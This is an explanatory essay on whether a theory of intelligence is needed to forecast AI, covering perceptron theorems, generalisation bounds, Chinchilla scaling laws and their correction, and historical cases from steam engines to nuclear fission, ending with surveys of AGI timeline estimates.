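Developers built language models without the theory of intelligence that McCarthy thought might take new Newtons and Einsteins to find. A forecaster who pushed the date back because that theory was missing would therefore have done worse than one who followed the price of computing.

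Hardware alone was still a poor guide to the year machines would match human intelligence. Supercomputers passed Moravec's 1988 threshold in 2004, almost two decades before computers could hold a useful conversation. Cotra's model was much better, because it counted training as well as speed and included a term for better algorithms. Its main error was its growth rate. Measurements of progress on harder tasks might have supplied the right rate, but a theory of intelligence would not have.

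Her interval was also too narrow at the early end, with only about a 10% chance of arrival by 2031. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, traced this to her use of single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. If she had given algorithmic progress a range that included threefold improvement a year, the model would have assigned much more probability to the early 2030s, even without a better central estimate.

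## What proofs about learning predicted, and what scaling laws added

Cotra took her scaling laws from experiments, although researchers had been proving theorems about neural networks for sixty years by then. Most of the theorems were correct, but they addressed narrower questions than forecasters were asking, and readers often thought they proved more than they did.

### Rosenblatt's guarantee

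The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1957. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. It learns from its mistakes by adding the inputs to its weights when it wrongly outputs 0 and subtracting them when it wrongly outputs 1.

By 1960 Rosenblatt and his colleagues had proved that if some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, this rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. A later version of the theorem limits the number of corrections to (*R*/γ)², where *R* is the length of the longest input vector and γ is the distance between the best possible boundary and the nearest example. If *R* is 1 and γ is 0.1, the perceptron needs at most 100 corrections, however many examples it is trained on. If γ is 0.01, the limit is 10,000.

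A few years after inventing the perceptron, its builders proved that training would end if the machine could do the task. This result, the perceptron convergence theorem, was a real theory of the method, but it did not show which tasks the perceptron could do.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Some very simple tasks are impossible for a perceptron. One is the "exclusive-or" function, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is on. Call the perceptron's weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and its threshold *t*. The output must be 0 when both inputs are off, so *t* can't be negative. Each input alone must trigger the output, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must both exceed *t*. Their sum is then greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

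Rosenblatt's machines had a fixed layer of units between the image and the adjustable weights, and each unit was connected to part of the image. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out how large that part would have to be for particular tasks. A machine can tell whether the number of dark points in an image is odd or even only if at least one unit is connected to all the points. Rosenblatt's Mark 1 had 400 light sensors and allowed each unit up to 40 connections, a tenth of what this task needs. To tell whether a figure on a grid of 100 by 100 points is in one piece, a machine needs some units that are each connected to many hundreds of points.

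With an extra layer of adjustable weights, a network can compute exclusive-or using just one hidden unit. That unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and then sends a strong negative signal that keeps the output off. A deep network whose units each have only a few connections could find whether 400 points contain an odd number of dark ones. It would combine the points in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on for nine rounds.

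Researchers had known since at least 1961 that networks with several layers could compute any such function. But they lacked a good way to train such networks, because when a deep network gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell which of its many weights to change. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about this, only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to many layers would be "sterile", and they called testing that judgement an important research problem.

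Many readers missed the difference between the theorems and the guess. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) wrote that people had read the book as proof that neural networks were finished, although it had shown "something much less than this". He conceded that the book misleadingly suggested that single-layer machines were the heart of the approach. He also admitted to some hostility, partly because he thought neural networks wasted research money.

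By then, backpropagation had supplied the missing training method. It replaces the perceptron's on-off threshold with a smooth curve, so that a tiny change in any weight makes a tiny change in the error. The program works backwards from the output, using calculus to find how each weight affects the error. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, a procedure called gradient descent. Papert discussed a small network that learned exclusive-or after 2,232 training cycles, and wondered whether to be impressed that it had learned at all or that it had taken so long.

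Minsky later complained of a "false rumor" that a slightly different training method had overcome the limits he and Papert had found. He was right that their theorems still hold for the machines they describe, and learning to tell odd from even across many inputs is still hard for deep networks. But in the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, he and Papert also predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would fail to scale up, because training would be slow and would get stuck. They knew the mathematics of neural networks extremely well, but this prediction was wrong, and gradient descent is the technique behind today's AI.

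### Did the book hold back the field?

Research on neural networks was already losing people and money before *Perceptrons* appeared, which doesn't fit well with the usual account that the book stopped such research for more than a decade. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had repeatedly tried and failed to train networks with several adjustable layers. By the mid-1960s it was moving to adaptive filters, which were later used to cancel echoes on telephone lines. At about the same time, a group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for neural networks and switched to building the robot Shakey. Rosenblatt continued his work until his death in 1971, but an official at the Office of Naval Research recalled that he had failed to attract larger grants well before the book appeared.

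Minsky and Papert's arguments had circulated for several years before their book appeared, so they were already influential by then. Even so, people left the field mainly because they couldn't train deeper networks. The book probably led more of them to leave and discouraged others from trying again.

The fifteen lost years of work on neural networks may have delayed the ideas, but they probably did not delay modern AI by much. A 1969 computer could have run the exclusive-or experiment in seconds, so someone could have discovered and demonstrated backpropagation then. But even the supercomputers of the 1980s were far too slow to train a useful language model.

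### A guarantee too loose to use

From the 1970s onwards, statistical learning theory addressed a different problem. A program that does well on its training examples may have learned the pattern or just memorised the examples, and the theory limits how much worse it can do on new examples.

Consider a single rule and *n* randomly drawn examples. The chance that its error rate on those examples is lower than its true error rate by more than ε is at most *e* to the power −2*n*ε². A learner that chooses from a set of |*H*| rules has |*H*| chances of being misled, so the theorem multiplies by that number. Setting the result equal to δ, the risk of failure one is willing to accept, and solving for ε gives

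$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 rules, 50,000 examples and a 5% risk of failure, the last term is 0.01, so the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the training error.

If a neural network has 1.65 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, there are about 2 to the power 53 million possible networks, and ln|*H*| is about 37 million. With the same 50,000 examples, the last term is about 19. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the true error rate is at most 1,900 percentage points above the training error, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the term to ten percentage points would take about 1.8 billion examples.

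More refined versions of the theory measure how flexible the set of rules is instead of counting the rules. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well the best rule in the set can match labels chosen by coin flips. If the set has a matching rule for every possible labelling, the measure reaches its maximum of 1, and the theory again gives no guarantee.

### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced the label of every training picture with a random one. A frog might now be labelled a lorry, and two similar frogs might have different labels. They then trained ordinary image-recognition networks without changing any settings.

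The networks learned the random labels perfectly, and did so quickly once they began to make progress. They also learned when Zhang and colleagues replaced the pictures with random pixels. A network trained on random labels was wrong about new pictures 90% of the time, the same as guessing. But the network with 1.65 million parameters, when trained on the real labels, misclassified only about 14% of new pictures, even without the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation. Those techniques lowered the figure to about 11%.

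The random-label experiment rules out the obvious defence of the classical theory, which is that something about the training restricts the network to fairly simple rules and makes it less flexible than its parameter count suggests. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a network restricted in this way would have failed to fit the random labels, so its training error would have been high, but the error was close to zero. The same procedure can therefore memorise noise and still generalise well from real data. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), a review, likewise concludes that Rademacher complexity is in most cases not powerful enough to capture what deep networks can do.

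An explanation has to depend on the data as well as the network. One possible explanation gives more weight to rules with short descriptions, as algorithmic probability does. For a rule that takes ℓ bits to describe, ℓ × ln 2 then replaces ln|*H*| in the formula. Memorising 50,000 random labels in ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, and the formula correctly gives no guarantee for a rule that long. If 10,000 bits were enough to describe what a network had learned from real labels, its true error rate would be at most 26 percentage points above its training error.

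This would explain the experiment if training on real data reliably produced networks with short descriptions. Many researchers believe something like this, but Simon and colleagues list it as an open problem. Nobody has shown in general that deep networks prefer simple rules, or even which definition of "simple" is the right one.

The classical picture also failed in a way that mattered more to builders. It suggested that as a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises, because a large model starts to fit the noise. In many experiments, the error does rise as the model becomes just large enough to fit every training example, but it falls again as the model grows further, a pattern called "double descent". For example, only one curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through ten noisy points, and it may swing wildly between them. With a hundred coefficients, infinitely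 many curves fit the same points, and common fitting methods produce one of the smoother ones.

The classical theorems gave only an upper limit on the error, and a limit of 1,900% is compatible with excellent performance, so they did not imply that large networks would fail. Someone who took the lack of a guarantee as a forecast of failure would have made much the same mistake as the readers of *Perceptrons* and expected little from the very large networks that later succeeded.

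### The Chinchilla formula

Researchers found scaling laws more directly, by measuring the error of many networks and fitting a curve. A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. In a power law like this, every doubling of one quantity reduces another by the same percentage.

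In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The first term is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never completely predictable. The second is the cost of having a finite model, and the third the cost of having finite data.

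DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

At that loss, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one in seven. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a higher loss for Gopher, 1.99, even though its training took nearly as much compute. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on a wide range of tests, and other companies began training smaller models on more text.

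But the formula had a flaw. Because training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, one can use the formula to find the model size with the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. For Chinchilla's compute, the printed formula gives 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues had also used two other methods, both of which gave an optimal size close to Chinchilla's actual size.

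Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). The original fit had suffered from problems with the program that searched for the best coefficients, and rounding the published values had made matters worse. Using 240 data points from the original experiments, they obtained

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

This gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97 and an optimum of 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind built. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the practical advice holds up well when the details of the analysis change.

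The correction matters more for forecasting. Here is the loss each version predicts when a developer splits compute optimally between model size and data.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 1.88 |
| 10²⁸ | 1.74 | 1.84 |

The two fits agree near the scale of the experiments but diverge at larger scales. At 10²⁸ FLOP they differ by 0.10, more than three times the reducible loss that would remain under the corrected fit. Most of the difference comes from the first term, which nobody can measure directly.

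Fitting such a curve also takes some luck. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a program starts from each point on a grid of possible coefficients and keeps the best result. The Chinchilla formula requires 4,500 starting points, and the choice of grid is "entirely heuristic".

A scaling law can predict the loss a model will reach with a given amount of compute, which none of the theorems could do. In the corrected fit, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the last decade. If that continued, the reducible loss would fall by about 22% a year, before counting any improvement in algorithms.

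The classical guarantee, by contrast, is still too loose to distinguish Chinchilla from Gopher. Chinchilla had twenty training tokens for every parameter, which makes the guarantee tighter than it would be with fewer. But if each parameter takes 16 bits, and if every token counts as an independent example (which it isn't), the last term in the theorem is about 0.53, so the guarantee holds only to within 53 percentage points.

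### What the loss leaves out

A forecaster still has to guess what a loss of 1.88 means for useful work, and a new ability can easily go unnoticed in an average. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model improves from hopeless at sums, with a loss of 5 on those tokens, to perfect, with a loss of 0. Its average loss falls by only 0.0005, which is too little to show in the table.

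A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a fifty-step task without error about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like the sudden arrival of an ability to someone who tracks only completed tasks.

In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, but said that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one test, for example, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

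To predict dates from loss, forecasters need a second empirical law that connects compute or loss to useful work. Genewein and colleagues call this the harder half of the problem. They consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but cite cases where simple ones fail. They think indexes that combine many benchmarks are a sounder basis for extrapolation. Other forecasters use the length of the tasks that AI can complete. All of these are also measurements, and they became available only after models could do some of the work.

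The formula also describes only pretraining. Companies now improve models considerably by rewarding them for solving problems and by letting them reason for longer before answering, and *N* and *D* don't measure either of these. A forecaster who relied only on the Chinchilla formula in 2022 could have predicted the loss of later models fairly well and still have been surprised by how good they were at mathematics.

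### Where the exponents come from

With an explanation of the exponents, forecasters might be able to predict when the curves will bend. Theorists have proposed several explanations. In one, a network learns separate skills, starting with those that are useful most often. If the usefulness of the *k*th skill is proportional to *k* to the power −(1 + *a*), then after the network has learned *n* skills, its remaining loss is roughly proportional to *n* to the power −*a*, which is a power law. Other explanations rely on the geometry of the data or on how networks pack many features into limited space. Hutter derived exponents for a very simple learner in 2021, a year after OpenAI had published its measurements.

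Several of these proposals trace the power law in the loss to a power law in language. In ordinary text, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. This pattern is known as Zipf's law. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) deduces neural scaling from it step by step, stating the assumptions each step needs. The paper explains the shape of the curve but leaves the values of the exponents for future work.

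Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted the values. Their three-step argument concerns how far back in a text a model can usefully look.

1. Words that are far apart are less strongly related. The strength of the relation between tokens *n* places apart falls roughly as *n* to the power −β.
2. A model trained on *P* tokens can detect a relation only if it stands out from random noise, which shrinks as *P* to the power −1/2. The furthest distance it can use therefore grows as *P* to the power 1/(2β).
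3. Seeing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty falls towards its minimum as *n* to the power −γ.

Putting the distance from step 2 into step 3 gives

$$\text{reducible loss} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by AI, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, they measured 0.265 and 0.94, which gives 0.141. Doubling the data should cut the reducible loss by about 12% for the stories and 9% for Wikipedia. The researchers trained small transformers on both collections, and the measured curves matched the predictions within the margin of error over most of the range they tested.

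This is the best result of its kind so far, and it includes no constant adjusted to make the answer come out right. But one of its inputs, γ, is hard to obtain without a trained network. There are far too many possible passages of text to measure γ by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of the models they trained on the most data. Different kinds of network gave nearly the same value, which supports their view that γ is a property of the text. A forecaster would still have to train a good model on a new collection of text before predicting how models would improve on it.

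The tests were also small, using models that could use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas current systems accept more than 100,000. The theory covers the effect of adding data when model size and compute are plentiful, but not the effect of adding size or compute. Cagnetta and colleagues raise the possibility that an undiscovered kind of network could learn faster from the same text, in which case the exponent would not limit future systems. Simon and colleagues cite the work as progress but say that no theory can yet predict exponents reliably across realistic settings.

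### Has any of it guided builders?

Companies use scaling laws to decide how large a model to train and on how much text, and the Chinchilla paper changed those decisions across the industry. The laws are empirical, though, and would have been equally useful for this if nobody had ever tried to explain their exponents.

The clearest success for theory is a method for choosing the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The best value for a small network is usually too high for a wide one, and trying many values on a huge model is too expensive. Greg Yang and colleagues studied networks as their layers become infinitely wide. They found that a network's internal features either freeze or keep developing during training, depending on the rule for adjusting the learning rate and the starting weights. They chose the rule that keeps the features developing and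 called it the maximal update parameterisation.

Under this rule, the best learning rate hardly changes with width. In 2022 Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters, copied the settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and did better than the published results. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the training. In this case the theory came first, and builders used it. But Simon and colleagues point out that the mathematics applies to very wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works so well on real ones.

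In other cases, engineers trained networks successfully before theorists could explain why the training worked. Classical theory holds that gradient descent becomes unstable if the curvature of the error surface exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20, and at a curvature of 21 each step would overshoot the minimum and land 10% further from it than it started. In 2021 researchers reported that when networks use all their data at every training step, the curvature typically climbs to this limit and stays there while the error continues to fall. Theorists have since explained how the overshooting pushes the network back towards flatter regions, and by 2025 they could predict much of the path that training takes.

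Theory has also inspired some of the programs that adjust the weights. One of them, Muon, has spread quickly since 2024, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of it to train its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2. Muon and similar methods work better than plain gradient descent on language models, but Simon and colleagues list the reason as an open problem.

These contributions make training cheaper and more reliable, but forecasters can't use them to estimate how much capability is still missing. Simon and colleagues hope for major progress on ten open problems, including the exponents and the preference for simple rules, within about a decade. The theory would then mature in the mid-2030s, several years after the date by which Legg expects minimal AGI.

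## Steam engines, aeroplanes, radio and fission: which came first

In 2017 the machine learning researcher Ali Rahimi compared his field to alchemy, because engineers relied on methods that nobody could explain. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that working devices have "almost always" come before the theory that explains them, and his examples included the steam engine and the aeroplane. If he is right, the lack of a theory of deep learning is no reason to expect AI to arrive late. The histories of steam engines, aeroplanes, radio and fission give his claim mixed support.

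| Technology | Working device | Main theory | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Newcomen, 1712 | Carnot's limit on heat engines, 1824 | Device first by 112 years |
| Aeroplane | The Wright brothers, 1903 | Lift, 1902–1906; the boundary layer, 1904 | About the same time |
| Radio | Marconi, 1895 | Maxwell's equations, 1865 | Theory first by 30 years |
| Nuclear reactor | Fermi's group, 1942 | Explanation of fission, 1939 | Theory first by nearly 4 years |

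### An engine before a theory of heat

Thomas Newcomen built his engine to pump water out of a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the outside air pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. The design wasted fuel because every stroke cooled the cylinder, which the next steam had to reheat. James Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, which kept the cylinder hot and saved about two-thirds of the coal. Yamamoto's *Historical Development in the Thought of Thermal Science* dates Watt's patent to 1769, 55 years before Sadi Carnot published his theory in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, which describes the steam engine as already "everywhere so well known".

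Carnot wanted to know whether there was a limit to the work an engine could get from heat, and whether some other fluid would do better than steam. He imagined a perfect engine that could also run backwards, using work to move heat from cold to hot. If another engine did better between the same two temperatures, it could drive the perfect one backwards and have work left over, which would be perpetual motion. So the limit depends only on the temperatures. In its later form, with temperatures measured from absolute zero, it is

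$$\text{maximum efficiency} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit on a steam engine's efficiency is 1 − 313/373, or 16%. Watt's engines achieved a few per cent. Raising the steam to 200°C increases the limit to 34%.

Carnot's essay attracted little notice before his death in 1832, according to the encyclopedia article *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, and Émile Clapeyron revived it in 1834. Engineers in Cornwall had already found by experience that high-pressure steam saved coal. Thermodynamics had more influence on later machines. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's ideal when he designed his engine in the 1890s. He had to give up the exact cycle he had planned and spent about four years on trials. In 1897 his engine turned 26% of its fuel's energy into work, roughly twice the efficiency of the best steam engines.

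A forecaster in 1700 who waited for a theory of heat before predicting the steam engine would have been more than a century late. In 1850, forecasters could have used that theory to calculate how much steam engines could still improve.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who studies the ethics of machine learning, objected to LeCun's comparison in an interview with VentureBeat. He argued that such engineers had built on natural science, while a metaphor about neurons had motivated deep learning. He has a point, since experimenters had demonstrated the force of air pressure decades before Newcomen used it. But there was no comparable science of heat, and heat determined how much coal an engine burned.

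### Measurement before a theory of lift

In May 1900, Wilbur Wright wrote that he had been "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man" (Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*). A year later he made his most famous forecast, telling his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. In a 1908 speech, reproduced by Great Aviation Quotes, Wilbur recalled the remark and said the shock of being wrong had made him refrain from all prediction since.

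In 1901 he had good reason to be discouraged, because the brothers' new glider produced far less lift than the published figures implied. Designers used the formula

lift = *k* × wing area × speed² × *C*

where *k* is a constant for air and *C* depends on the wing's shape and angle. In pounds, square feet and miles per hour, the standard value of *k* was 0.005. The Wrights worked out from their gliders that it should be about 0.0033. For a wing of 300 square feet at 25 miles an hour, with *C* at 0.5, the old value promises 469 pounds of lift and the corrected one 309.

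That autumn they built a small wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan, and within about two months they had measured *C* for dozens of model wings. Their 1902 glider, based on these measurements, flew well. Wilbur's forecast had assumed progress would continue at its 1901 pace, when each test required a full-sized glider and a trip to the coast, but the wind tunnel made experiments much quicker and easier.

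Theory would have made his forecast worse. Earlier scientists had used Newton's mechanics to derive a rule that the force on a flat plate is proportional to the square of the sine of its angle to the wind. Under this rule, the force on a plate at 5 degrees is less than 1% of the force when it faces the wind, but the real force at that angle is many times larger than the rule predicts. Anyone who trusted the rule would have thought flight nearly hopeless.

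The Wrights used none of the better aerodynamic theory being developed in the same years. Martin Kutta in 1902 and Nikolai Joukowski in 1906 related lift to the circulation of air around a wing. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl showed that friction acts mainly in the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to the surface. Simon and colleagues note that aerodynamic theory later led to better aircraft and a better understanding of how birds fly.

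Wilbur kept making predictions despite what he said in his speech. By October 1905, according to American Heritage, the brothers' third machine could bank, turn and stay up for half an hour. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of 1 January 1908, Wright held to his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. Twelve days later Henri Farman flew a circuit of more than a kilometre in France, according to Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*. Farman's machine had no controls for banking and skidded round its turns, so Wright could have argued that the problem was still unsolved. But Farman was clearly closer than the letter suggested. Although Wright understood flight better than anyone except his brother, he knew little about his rivals' progress.

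### Waves that Maxwell predicted

James Clerk Maxwell's equations implied that electric and magnetic disturbances travel through space as waves. He calculated their speed from laboratory measurements of electricity and magnetism, and it matched the speed of light. Experimenters could also use the theory to predict that a circuit oscillating 50 million times a second would send out waves six metres long, short enough to measure indoors. Heinrich Hertz produced and measured such waves in 1887 and 1888, more than twenty years after Maxwell published.

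The inventor David Hughes had already detected radio waves in 1879, without the theory and without recognising what he had found. He noticed that a sparking circuit made clicks in a receiver with no wire between them, and he picked up the signals several hundred metres down a London street. Leading scientists who visited him said it was ordinary induction, the influence of one circuit on another nearby, and he dropped the matter.

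Hertz knew the theory but was a poor forecaster of radio. In 1889 an engineer asked him about sending telephone currents through the air. Hertz answered that they oscillated too slowly and would need mirrors as large as a continent. He was right, because a wave that oscillates 1,000 times a second is 300 kilometres long. Six years later Guglielmo Marconi avoided the difficulty by switching much faster oscillations on and off to send Morse code.

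Marconi increased his range largely by trial and error, using taller aerials and grounding his equipment. In 1901 he reported receiving a signal across the Atlantic, although physicists expected radio waves to travel in straight lines into space instead of following the Earth's curve. In 1902 Oliver Heaviside and Arthur Kennelly separately proposed the explanation, which is that an electrically conducting layer high in the atmosphere sends the waves back down.

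LeCun lists radio as an invention that preceded its theory, by which he means the information theory Claude Shannon published in 1948. Radio came 53 years before Shannon's theory but 30 years after Maxwell's equations. Anyone who uses a case like this has to explain why one theory counts and the other doesn't.

### Moonshine and the chain reaction

Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace forty years of forecasts about atomic energy. By 1904 Ernest Rutherford had concluded that atoms held enormous energy, but nobody knew how to release it at will. In September 1933 he told the British Association that anyone who claimed they could use atomic energy with the means and knowledge of the time was "talking moonshine".

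The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) left out this important qualification and reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. The qualification doesn't fully excuse Rutherford, though, because he also said that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy on a commercial scale.

His reasoning was sound for the method he knew. Physicists could split lithium by firing protons at it, and each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million succeeded. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experimenter got back about one six-millionth of the energy spent, a gap that better machines could hardly close.

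Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about the speech and thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons carry no charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself, and nobody would have to supply energy for each collision. Szilard patented the idea in 1934, but he didn't know which element would work. He favoured beryllium, partly because a published value for the mass of helium was wrong. He also wanted to test all 92 elements but could not raise the £2,000 or so he thought it would cost.

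The right element was uranium, and Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting it since 1934 without realising. They thought they were making new, heavier elements, because physicists expected a neutron to knock at most a small piece off a nucleus. In this case accepted theory delayed the discovery. In 1936 Niels Bohr said that practical atomic energy seemed "remoter" the more physicists learned. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element about half as heavy, among the products of uranium and hesitated to believe it.

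Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks. They treated the nucleus as a drop of liquid that a neutron could set wobbling until it broke in two, and calculated that each split would release about 200 million electron volts. Szilard, who had just asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent, cabled to cancel the request.

Even then, experts disagreed about whether a chain reaction was possible. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that Fermi put the chance at about 10%. Physicists soon measured that each split releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, so a chain reaction continues if at least 40% of them split another nucleus. The average number of new splits that each split causes is called *k*, and a reactor needs *k* to reach 1.

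A pile can sustain a chain reaction only if its multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, reaches 1. Fermi's group could measure progress towards that figure by building small piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain a reaction. In 1941 their arrangement would have reached only about 0.87, even in a pile of unlimited size. By the summer of 1942 purer materials and a better layout had raised this to just above 1, and Fermi could calculate how large a real pile had to be. The Chicago pile, built up in layers, first sustained a reaction on 2 December 1942, at about the layer he had predicted.

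Szilard was a better guide than Rutherford because he looked for what would make atomic energy possible, while Rutherford judged the methods he already had. But until 1939 Szilard had no basis for predicting a date either. After that, a forecaster who understood *k* could at least see how far the builders had to go, although their speed also depended on a wartime budget.

### Which conditions AI meets

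Builders could do without theory when a crude version was cheap to try and already useful. Newcomen's engine was very inefficient, but coal mines had plenty of cheap fuel, so it was still worth running, and every improvement saved money. A nuclear pile with a multiplication factor *k* of 0.99 can't sustain a chain reaction, so it produces no useful power. Nobody would have stacked hundreds of tons of very pure graphite around uranium without a theory predicting that it would work.

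In this respect AI is much more like steam. Simon and colleagues point out that experiments on neural networks are cheap and quick, and that researchers can record every weight at every step of training. The largest training runs are very expensive, but companies can test ideas on small models first and sell imperfect products along the way. Engineers can also tell that a network is making fewer mistakes without a theory, whereas Hughes needed one to recognise a radio wave.

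Both conditions suggest that builders can keep improving today's methods without a theory. They give less reason to expect progress on abilities that those methods aren't visibly improving, because trial and error needs visible improvement to guide it. LeCun now thinks the field needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, in *Learning Abstractions*). This is compatible with his view in 2017, since someone can invent a new design before anyone explains it.

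The comparison with thermodynamics is weaker for forecasting dates. Genewein and colleagues describe Universal AI as theoretically well understood, and like Carnot's theory it describes the best possible performance. But an engineer could calculate Carnot's limit from two thermometer readings and compare a real engine's efficiency with it. Nobody can compute AIXI's performance, so nobody can say what percentage of it a language model has reached.

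The closest practical equivalent is the constant in the Chinchilla formula, the loss below which no model can go. But estimates of it differ, and it limits only how well a model predicts text. Forecasters also have no equivalent of *k* = 1, a threshold they know in advance will be enough.

### Four examples, and who uses them

Four cases can't establish how often theory comes first, especially when people choose them because they are famous successes. These four leave out nuclear fusion, for example. Badash and colleagues describe how Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that stars get their energy by turning hydrogen into helium. Two years later Francis Aston calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. More than a century later, no fusion power station supplies a grid. If we looked only at fission, a machine would seem to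 follow sound theory within four years, but once we include fusion, sound theory seems to be very little help in predicting the date.

People on different sides of the AI debate draw on the same history. LeCun cites Watt and Carnot to defend engineers who work without a theory. Rahimi replied in *Response to Yann LeCun* that he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems to help people share what they had learned. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of AI, uses Fermi's 10% estimate to warn against dismissing a possibility because it seems remote.

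A sceptic can answer with the many forecasts that failed before 1939. In 1900, for example, the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps. Someone who predicted every January from 1903 to 1942 that there would be no nuclear reactor within five years would have been right 35 times and wrong the last five. Three of those errors came in 1940 or later, when fission and its explanation were already in print, so a forecaster who followed the physics could have avoided them.

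## Whether a new idea is still needed: the dispute behind current dates

People who follow AI closely still disagree by decades about when machines will match human intelligence. Some of the gap comes from their different definitions. Much of the rest comes from disagreement over whether today's methods are enough or something basic is missing.

### Dates from the 2020s to the 2050s

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers, collected 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence in late 2023. Combined, they gave a 10% chance of it by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had hardly moved in earlier surveys. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked nearly 300 researchers a similar question in 2019 and got 2060. The same method gave 2058 for the 2016 answers, and the 2022 survey gave 2060 again. ChatGPT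 came out a few months after the 2022 survey, and by the 2023 survey the date had moved 13 years closer.

The Forecasting Research Institute has newer figures from AI experts and superforecasters, whom it surveyed in April and May 2026. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

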